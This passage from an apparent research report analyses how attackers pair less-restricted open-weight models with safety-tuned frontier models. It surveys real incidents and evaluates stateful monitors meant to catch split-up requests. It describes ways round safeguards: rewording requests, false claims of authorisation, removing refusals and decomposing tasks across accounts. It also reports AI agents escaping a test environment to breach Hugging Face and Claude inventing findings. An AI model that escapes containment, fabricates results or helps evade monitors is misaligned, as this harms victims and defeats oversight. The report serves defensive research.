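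Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Unreleased models matter little for uplift because an attacker can't use them, so the private test results matter more. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

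*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a newer general comparison, counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put two leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and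 not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months.

AISI warned that these results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap widened after July.

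Z.ai itself reported better results. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires turning a vulnerability into a working attack.

### The gap in different skills

A lag in months is an average across skills, and open models have nearly caught up in some and are far behind in others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 alongside several closed models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because it was already publicly available.

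| Test | Kind of task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in public software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on browser flaws | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
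| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

The last column shows roughly the most that GPT-5.5 could add for each kind of task. An attacker whose problem resembled the science questions could gain perhaps four points, and that difference could be due to chance. For hacking puzzles, the most an attacker could gain was 31 points. Scores on the science questions were near 100%, which left little room for a difference, so harder questions might well show a larger one.

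SWE-bench and PortBench both test software work, but the difference is six points on SWE-bench and 36 on PortBench. PortBench isn't public, so its problems are less likely to be in a model's training data. That can't fully explain the larger difference, because ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public and also show large differences. Task difficulty probably matters too.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, narrowed some of these differences. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not manage to run arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome in that test, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 would therefore have been of little use to an attacker who needed that ability.

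On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best closed models reached 28.5. It still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten and the attempts were independent, ten tries would give a 65% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt has no consequences in a simulation without defenders, but on a real network it may raise an alarm.

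The best model available to an attacker also depends on the attacker's resources. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's parameters, but there are 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so running the model privately takes a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less. Someone with a single such chip may therefore gain more from a closed model than a well-funded group. Price is hardly an obstacle for those who can pay a hosting company. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they roughly matched.

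### Open models without their refusals

CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so CAISI's figures could understate what an attacker can do with the model. They probably don't understate it by much for building software attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it worked as an agent and nobody stated a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting similar work. Even unmodified, these models may be permissive enough to serve as the less-restricted agent for some cyber tasks.

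Removing refusals matters more for requests that are obviously harmful. In 2024, Lermen and colleagues built an agent from an altered Llama 3.1 70B, but open-weight agents have since improved so much that the experiment is now mostly of historical interest.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, measures how much ability refusals were holding back. It multiplies a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous chemistry by the share of dangerous requests it complies with:

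*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

A model that is 70% accurate and complies 10% of the time would score 0.07 (accuracy times compliance). If removing its refusals raised compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, it would score 0.63. FAR.AI found that, with refusals removed, this score grew with size across Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Refusal training therefore holds back the most capability in the largest models, which are also the ones an attacker would want. The measure is crude because the accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions and the compliance from a subset of them reworded as open questions. A model might be less accurate on the requests it used to refuse.

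Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers played the part of an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and preserved its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biology, where it could use a web browser.

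The altered model scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's internal tests. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On average, it did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested a version of o3 that didn't refuse. They treated its scores as an approximate upper bound on what an attacker could get from the public version by persuading it or by splitting up a task, citing Jones and colleagues on task splitting. On that assumption, the biology results imply that directing o3 would have added little for an attacker who could train gpt-oss this well. But few attackers could, and o3 wasn't the most capable model available. OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, and that model could have added more.

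### Pairing current models

Russinovich and colleagues came fairly close to testing a current open-weight agent directing a current frontier model. Their most successful orchestrator, Gemma 4 31B, came out in April 2026, the same month as GPT-5.5, one of the models it queried.

The orchestrators were far from the best models an attacker could download. None had more than 31 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about ninety times as many. When Gemma 4 31B solved a hacking puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, the experiment showed that Gemma needed the help, but GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 might have solved the same puzzle alone, so the measured gains could overstate uplift. They could also understate what pairing can do, because a larger orchestrator might have asked better questions and completed more of the remaining tasks.

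A better test would give the same tasks to the best open-weight model alone, to that model with a frontier consultant, and to the consultant with its refusals removed. The difference between the first two results would be the uplift. Comparing the second and third would show how much of the consultant's ability the orchestrator failed to use.

### How long the advantage lasts

If open models keep following a few months behind, pairing mainly gives an attacker early access. Someone who waits four to seven months can do roughly the same work with a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before the same abilities spread without safeguards. Successful pairing would shorten that preparation time by giving attackers some of those abilities sooner.

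Waiting for open models can set an attacker back, though, because a flaw that a closed model can find now may be patched by the time an open model can find it months later. Each new frontier release also renews the advantage of directing the strongest model, even if open models soon catch up with it.

A second possibility is that the average lag is misleading because open models take much longer to acquire the rarest and hardest skills. Kimi K3 didn't achieve full control in any of the 41 browser tasks, which supports this. But in October, Epoch reported that a newer open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The browsers and models differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an open model could evidently do this kind of work within months.

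The best closed models had improved again by December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without planting a route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Such a change would be hard to predict from an average score. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI plans to test other companies' models, which may show how far behind the open models are on this task.

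A lasting gap in such skills would leave more room for uplift, but an orchestrator might not be able to use much of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and combined what they learned across several systems. This work is hard to divide into harmless-looking questions because each step depends on what came before. With GPT-5.5, Gemma 4 31B recovered a larger share of the self-contained puzzles than of the attacks on real software, which is consistent with this, but the numbers are small and neither test comes close to a 15-hour intrusion.

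## Reported attacks and who directed whom

Russinovich and colleagues showed that an open-weight agent can sometimes finish a hacking task by consulting a stronger model. It is harder to find out whether real attackers work this way. AI companies can examine what customers ask their models, and they report some of the abuse they find. Security researchers also find servers that attackers left open by mistake, with prompts and stolen data still on them.

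An AI company's records cover only the requests that reached its own models. If another model wrote those requests, they may look much like requests from a person or a script. An attacker's server can hold traces of every model the attacker used from that machine, so it is usually better evidence of who directed whom.

For each case, we need to know whether a person, a script or a model decided what to ask next and, if it was a model, whether it was less restricted than the model doing the work. We also need to know whether the model doing the work was safety-tuned and more capable than its director.

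### Claude directing Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and confirms a handful of breaches.

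One model directed another in this campaign, but both were Claude. The group's software used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks and give them to Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests but gives no calculation.

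The operators persuaded Claude to orchestrate the attack by lying about who they were and what the work was for, and the work was split into smaller tasks for the sub-agents. Once deceived, Claude planned much of the attack itself, so the campaign didn't need a less-restricted orchestrator.

It isn't entirely clear how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude as the orchestrator in one passage but elsewhere credits the group's software with tracking each attack, moving it from phase to phase and combining the results, so an ordinary program may have done much of the directing. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check its results. A weaker orchestrator would also get exaggerated or invented findings from a stronger subordinate, and would probably be worse at noticing them.

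In an extortion case Anthropic had reported in August 2025, a person directed Claude Code, the company's coding agent, much more closely. A year later, systems of agents had become common among the attackers Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose lead agent divided work among many subagents. The group, which included at least two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency. Anthropic says the group used Claude to orchestrate its work, so the lead agent was presumably Claude too.

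Different models may have worked together in two other cases. GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist, got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations. The hacktivist had sub-agents check findings "from different AI models". These could have been other companies' models or several versions of Claude. Either way, asking an agent to check another model's findings doesn't put that model in charge. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, ran agents that tested websites for weaknesses without supervision. The agents ran through a local gateway to language models, but Anthropic doesn't say which models were behind it.

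GTG-50020 also tried more than a dozen ways of getting access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This suggests that at least some attackers want a stronger model than they have, which would give them a reason to try pairing. But Anthropic points out that stolen access to Claude is valuable for other reasons too, because criminals can resell it, use computing power at the owner's expense and make the attack look like the owner's activity.

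A script can also direct a model into harmful work. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a France-based advertising agency, whose software sent Claude requests in a fixed format and published the results. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but attracted little attention from real readers. The agency didn't need a model to plan the operation, because each request looked like ordinary writing or editing.

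### DeepSeek and Claude in the FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used weak passwords and exposed management ports to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* attributes the scale of the campaign to "multiple commercial generative AI services", which its summary doesn't name. According to TechCentral.ie, the attacker then stole password databases from several victims and tried to reach their backup systems, possibly to prepare for ransomware, but moved on when a target was well defended.

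The security blog Cyber and Ramen identified the models in a separate analysis of the attacker's server, which several outlets relay. Amazon had also found the server, and Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that the server held AI-written attack plans. According to CyberInsider, the attacker's own software queried both DeepSeek and Claude for plans, priorities and assessments of weaknesses, and folders labelled with Claude's name held task results and stored prompts. Cyber Security News distinguishes their roles more clearly, reporting that DeepSeek wrote the plans and Claude carried out the assessments. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* adds that Claude could run attack tools without anyone approving each command.

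Of these cases, this one comes closest to a less-restricted model directing a safety-tuned one. DeepSeek's models were more permissive than Claude in the experiments described earlier, though they still refused some hazardous tasks. But none of the outlets reports that Claude received DeepSeek's plans as instructions. The attacker's software may have sent both models the same information and collected their answers, in which case neither model directed the other. Even if Claude received the plans, DeepSeek could have decided what to ask next only if the software also sent Claude's replies back to DeepSeek.

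It is also unclear how much Claude added. The logs of one deployment cover 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Amazon concluded that AI gave the attacker efficiency and scale rather than deeper technical skill. A capable open-weight model might have done much of this work alone, though that would need testing.

### An intruder with Claude and Codex

The best record of an attacker's instructions comes from a much less organised operation. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions in which an intruder used Claude Code and, less often, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The logs and other files document breaches of at least 14 companies. The intruder had taken over a server, and its owner copied the intruder's working directory and gave it to the researchers. The directory contained the intruder's prompts and the models' reasoning,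 so the researchers could see who was giving the instructions.

A person gave the orders in the attacks described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He often typed a short, vague order and left Claude to work out the steps. He was inexperienced enough to have Claude edit a résumé with his full name on it. The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money.

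Claude Opus 4.5 recorded nine policy violations and GPT-5.2-Codex recorded one, or about one for every hundred sessions. The intruder got around most of them by rewording his request and repeating a false claim that the work was authorised. Most of the violations came late, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which revealed the purpose his false claim had hidden. Both models often recognised that this was unlikely to be part of a legitimate security test, but he eventually got suggestions anyway. This count may understate how often the models resisted, because a model can also decline in an ordinary reply.

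*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) paraphrases OALABS as suggesting that another AI may have written some of the prompts. If so, the other model helped the intruder with persuasion, but it wouldn't have directed the attack unless it also held the goal and chose the next step. Kashif also describes the prompts as full of typing and grammar mistakes, so the intruder probably wrote most of them himself. The server's logs can't show whether another AI wrote any of them, because a chatbot he used on another device would have left no record there.

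An OALABS editor thinks less restrictive models such as Kimi could probably have done the same work, though OALABS didn't test this. If that is right, Claude and Codex provided little uplift in this case, and the intruder may have used Claude mainly because he had stolen access to it. Either way, so few requests were blocked that he had little reason to put a less-restricted model between himself and Claude.

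### Attackers with several models to choose from

Another attacker had both a permissive agent and access to stronger models. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking attacker ran DeepSeek as an autonomous agent in 2026, using an open-source framework. The attacker also set up Claude Code and Codex. Unit 42 doesn't describe DeepSeek giving work to either, and the Claude logs contained little more than connection tests.

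Codex may have played a larger part, but its logs weren't on the server. The attacker had given Codex full access to folders used for developing attacks, and Unit 42 considers the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks notable.

DeepSeek chose targets and tried to attack them without further instructions, but it didn't breach any. Working manually, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the autonomous attacks failed narrowly, because the targets happened to lack a setting the attacks needed or required a login that blocked them. A stronger model might therefore not have helped with those targets.

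OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that after repeated attempts it disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that controls like these probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. If so, the safeguards worked fairly well, since the attacker changed models instead of finding a way around them. But the safeguards might not have caught requests that looked harmless, and without the Codex logs there is no way to know whether the attacker sent any.

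CloudSEK, another security company, describes a criminal who ran Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents alongside one another, giving them tasks and monitoring them through a messaging app. The open-source agents' names don't show which models they used, so one of them may have used a less-restricted model. Rapid7 found a phishing operator who changed providers when a model began to resist, then tried to jailbreak the next provider's model.

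Lying to a strong model or switching to a permissive one is much simpler than building an orchestrator that can plan around refusals. In most of these cases, it is also unclear whether the strong model consistently refused or whether a permissive one would have failed alone, so pairing them may have added little. The attackers mostly used models below the frontier. Anthropic's September report covers only one case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities (illicit distillation).

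### The limits of incident reports

None of these cases shows a less-restricted model directing a more capable, safety-tuned one. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one would be unusually hard to detect.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts involved in malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had banned all of them, so the study doesn't cover attackers who went undetected. As an invented example, suppose a company caught half of the attackers who openly argued with its model but only one in fifty of those who split the work into harmless-looking requests. If the two groups were the same size, it would catch 25 of the first for every one of the second.

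Evidence from exposed servers has a different bias, because it comes from attackers who made mistakes. An attacker who leaves a server open or sends Claude a résumé is probably less likely than average to have carefully divided work between models. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected prompt logs from attackers' computers that ran applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these attackers mostly used closed models. But those applications mostly run closed models, so the sample would probably lean that way even if many other attackers used open ones.

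The companies that publish these reports also have an interest in how readers see them. Anthropic sells the model that the attackers misused, and benefits from appearing capable and vigilant. Unit 42's report lists Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the threats it describes. These interests could lead the companies to exaggerate how much AI accomplished, but give them less reason to misreport which model gave the instructions. Anthropic wrote that the GTG-1002 case probably reflected how attackers use other frontier models, but acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used.

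A folder with Claude's name on it in an attacker's files shows which tool the attacker set up, but doesn't necessarily show which model answered. Anthropic found resellers who advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The attacker Unit 42 reported on also reached Claude and Codex through a third-party service.

Anthropic's reports also use the word "uplift" differently, to mean the harm an attacker does with AI compared with what they would do without any. By that measure, Claude gave many of these attackers substantial uplift. The reports provide almost no evidence about how much more harm the attackers did with Claude than they would have done with the best alternative model.

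The table summarises who directed whom in the main cases and the evidence for each answer.

| Case | Who or what directed the work? | Was a less-restricted model in charge? | Was the working model safety-tuned and more capable than its director? | Source and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People, the group's software and Claude | No | Safety-tuned; Claude also directed | Anthropic, from its own records |
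| GTG-10007 | People and a lead agent, presumably Claude | Apparently not | Safety-tuned; probably no more capable | Anthropic, from its own investigation |
| GTG-50029 | One person, with a framework for managing sub-agents | Not shown | Claude was safety-tuned; other models unnamed | Anthropic, from its own investigation |
| Fake news sites | People, using a script | No | Safety-tuned; no directing model to compare | Anthropic, from its own investigation |
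| FortiGate campaign | A person, through software that queried DeepSeek and Claude | Not shown; DeepSeek wrote plans | Claude was safety-tuned; relative ability not reported | Exposed server, as CyberInsider and others relay |
| Breaches of 14 companies | One person | Not shown; another AI may have written some prompts | Safety-tuned; far more skilled than the intruder | OALABS, from full session logs |
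| DeepSeek campaign | A person, then DeepSeek working alone | Yes, but not shown to direct another model | No, DeepSeek did the autonomous work; Codex's part unknown | Unit 42, from an exposed server |
| Mixed fleet of agents | One person | Not shown | Claude Code and Codex ran alongside open-source agents | CloudSEK, from an exposed directory |

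## Countermeasures that have been tested and what they cost

Anthropic identified the GTG-1002 espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate Claude sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). Connecting that evidence as requests arrived might have stopped the campaign sooner, and researchers have now tested several monitors that work this way. Safety instructions in the subordinate model's prompt are a weaker option because they had little effect in the delegation experiments and a hostile orchestrator could leave them out.

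### Judging one account's requests together

The simplest stateful monitor keeps a list of an account's requests and runs a classifier on the whole list. A classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a list of just the latest requests soon loses older ones. In the study that introduced BSD, Brown and colleagues instead kept a buffer of each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30, regardless of age. One model scores every request to determine which ones stay in the buffer. After each new request, a second model assesses from the buffer whether the user appears harmful. If so, the service refuses that user's later requests.

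To test detectors, Brown and colleagues generated split requests and persuasion attempts from two sets of biology questions, one that Claude had refused and one that frontier models almost never refuse. The detector had to identify which set each request came from. The test is fairly hard because the requests counted as harmless also concern hazardous biology.

The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

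| Detector | Persuasion attempts | Split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, one request at a time | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same, trained on examples of these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Trained Llama Guard, reading a user's buffer | – | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, without the buffer | – | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B, reading a user's buffer | – | 0.86 |

Split tasks were harder to detect than persuasion both before and after training. The buffer barely helped the small classifier but helped the larger general model a lot, probably because finding a pattern in 30 requests takes more reasoning than scoring one.

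An AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a detector can score 0.86 and still be of little use at the low false-alarm rates that a large provider needs. Brown and colleagues also found that false alarms rose considerably for every detector when only a small part of a user's traffic was harmful.

Low false-alarm rates matter because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are attackers, and a monitor catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It would flag 80 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 100 honest users, and 44% of flagged accounts would belong to attackers. The provider's staff could review 180 accounts much more easily than 10,000, but automatically suspending all 180 would still punish more honest users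 than attackers.

A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts users, conversations or requests. If a monitor wrongly blocks one request in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an honest user who sends 200 requests has an 18% chance of being blocked at least once.

Monitoring by account cannot see work that an attacker spreads over several accounts or providers.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

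In their 2026 follow-up, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that compares conversations from all of a provider's accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score, and the system then groups the conversation with earlier ones that have a similar meaning. If the conversation looks suspicious alone, or its group contains enough suspicious ones, a language model reviews the most suspicious conversations together and judges whether they belong to an attack. This last step is slow but rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

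Brown and colleagues tested an attack similar to the one this report is about. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b received a hacking task and gave parts of it to GPT-5.2 agents, each in a separate conversation. The researchers mixed these conversations with harmless ones, mostly records of coding agents, at 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, to make their judgments.

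| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor was consistently better, but its false-alarm rates would be a serious problem on a real service. At a rate of 1.47%, it would wrongly block 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Some of these false alarms come from the test policy, which Brown and colleagues deliberately made strict enough to block some legitimate security work. But the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and attacks on a real service are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

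The detection rates also somewhat overstate the protection, because an attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, even if the orchestrator already had most of what it needed. The time to detection therefore matters as much as the rate. By one measure of the slowest detections, the stateful monitor took about 25 attacker turns to catch an attack, and the ordinary monitor took about 37.

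Attacks that stay within one conversation are much easier to catch. *Sequential monitors* evaluate a conversation as it accumulates. *TwinGate* describes an early lightweight version by Yueh-Han and colleagues, which tracks the direction of a user's requests within a session. When Brown and colleagues split tasks within a single conversation, even their ordinary monitor caught essentially all of the attacks at modest false-alarm rates, but it caught only about a fifth of those spread over separate conversations. An ordinary monitor that can read the whole conversation may therefore be enough against an orchestrator that keeps using the same one. The subordinates in DecompBench lost their history after every step, so a monitor limited to one conversation would have had much less evidence.

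Six people with full access to the stateful monitor's workings then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They made more than 100,000 attempts and found weaknesses in how it grouped requests and how long it retained ambiguous ones. Brown and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitor. It caught all 29 sessions in which an attacker split a task within one conversation, and 82% of the sessions in which attackers tried to manipulate the monitor itself. It also helped against ordinary persuasion, which surprised the researchers, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt across sessions. A less-restricted agent that tries many variations on a refused request might produce a similar pattern. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently careful attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

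### When honest users ask for the same things

A monitor that compares requests by meaning still has to distinguish one attacker with five accounts from five strangers with similar questions. *TwinGate* tries to do this without account information. It uses two programs that each convert a request into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers trained one program to give similar numbers to parts of the same harmful project, even when their topics differ. The other, which they left untrained, helps avoid flagging people who merely share a topic. In the researchers' own tests, *TwinGate* detected more than 76% of harmful projects and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

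*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same lead author, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. It tested defences on honest requests for exactly the same pieces of code the attacker requested. The honest requests differed from the attacker's only in how the answers were used afterwards, which the provider couldn't see.

Their attack used a version of Qwen3.5-35B with its refusals removed as the planner. Two commercial models refused all 491 synthetic hacking tasks screened. For 262 of them (53%), the altered Qwen couldn't do the task directly, but it could write a plan, get every part from a safety-tuned service and combine the parts into a program that passed its tests. DecompBench had used a safety-tuned planner, so this is better evidence that a less-restricted planner can get harmful work from a safety-tuned model.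 However, the tasks were favourable to the planner because much of the division was already in the specification, which listed two to six required outputs, and the plan had one request for each.

Sun and colleagues then worked out the best that any defence could do if accounts gave no clue to who was combining the answers. A defender can stop a task by blocking just one of its necessary parts, and should choose the part that the fewest honest users request. If *D* is the number of honest requests for those cheapest parts, added up over all the tasks, and the defender is willing to block *B* honest requests on average, then:

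*lowest possible attack success = 1 − B / D*

For the 91 tasks in the main experiment, stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 honest requests (*D*), or 17.5%. If a provider were willing to block only 1%, about 114 requests, an attacker who gets one attempt at each part would still have a 94% chance of success on whichever task has the least protection.

Real monitors did slightly worse. Sun and colleagues allowed each one to block up to 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best monitor within both limits, which checks a running summary of related requests, let 97.6% of attacks through. *TwinGate* blocked nothing at the setting the researchers selected in advance. Its settings that met only the limit on matching requests blocked 43–63% of unrelated traffic, far more than in its original test. Even a monitor given the exact piece of code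 each request would produce had to block 22% of the matching honest requests to stop every attack.

These results depend on how many honest users make requests like the attacker's. On a group of new tasks with only one matching honest request for each attack request, the summary-based monitor reduced attack success to 40% when the attacker had one try at each part, but success rose to 84% with five tries. Sun and colleagues built the honest traffic themselves, so nobody knows which of the ratios of honest to attack requests they tested is closest to a real service's. Ordinary coding questions probably have many honest matches, but some steps in hazardous chemistry may have very few.

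Knowing more about the accounts can help a defender much more than reading the text better. If honest users return through stable, recognisable accounts and the attacker appears through new ones, the defender can be stricter with newcomers. Stopping every one-attempt attack would then, in theory, mean refusing about 0.8% of the matching honest requests, down from 17.5%. Repeated attempts reduced this advantage too. With those refusals limited to 1%, attack success rose to 37% with two attempts at each part and 92% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective protection needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks, a real cost for opening new accounts, or control over how customers use the answers.

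None of these experiments combined traffic from more than one company. Companies would have to share information about suspicious requests to catch an attack split between them, and they may be reluctant to show one another what their customers ask.

### Checking who the customer is

OpenAI already ties some of its models' abilities to a customer's identity. Its Daybreak programme gives approved security workers fewer refusals and access to specialised models. OpenAI describes the Daybreak Blue level as being for defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. It reduces refusals on several general models but not on GPT-6 Astra. Daybreak Red is for authorised work that can include attacking a system to test it. It requires separate approval and stronger verification, and it covers Astra and specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

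OpenAI checks applicants' identities and considers the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, customers must also accept monitoring, restrictions on use and a legal declaration.

This mainly protects against people who want a model with fewer refusals to do openly dangerous work. It does less against decomposition, because the public model already accepts the requests in a divided task. Daybreak could help indirectly by letting OpenAI make the public model stricter while approved defenders keep their access. Verified accounts also provide some of the identity evidence that the monitors above lacked, but only for customers who apply.

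TechRadar reports that some approved companies can now build these models into products for their own clients. OpenAI might then receive requests from many people through one company's account. Unless the company identifies each person to OpenAI, a stateful monitor could mistake several unrelated clients for one attacker or miss an attacker among them.

OpenAI's published results for the models in Daybreak concern capability. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* compares how well the models turn a browser vulnerability into a working attack, and reports that trusted customers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to speed up defensive work. In the standard version of the browser test, the general GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access did better than the specialised model. These results help show what an approved customer gains. To show how well Daybreak prevents misuse, OpenAI would need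 to report figures such as how many harmful projects its checks stopped and how many legitimate applicants it turned away.

### Defenders who meet the same refusals

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual restrictions on hacking for the test. When Hugging Face began to investigate, it didn't yet know who was behind the attack.

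Hugging Face's staff wanted a language model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish somebody responding to an attack from the attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable, while The Indian Express refers more generally to tools from OpenAI or Anthropic.

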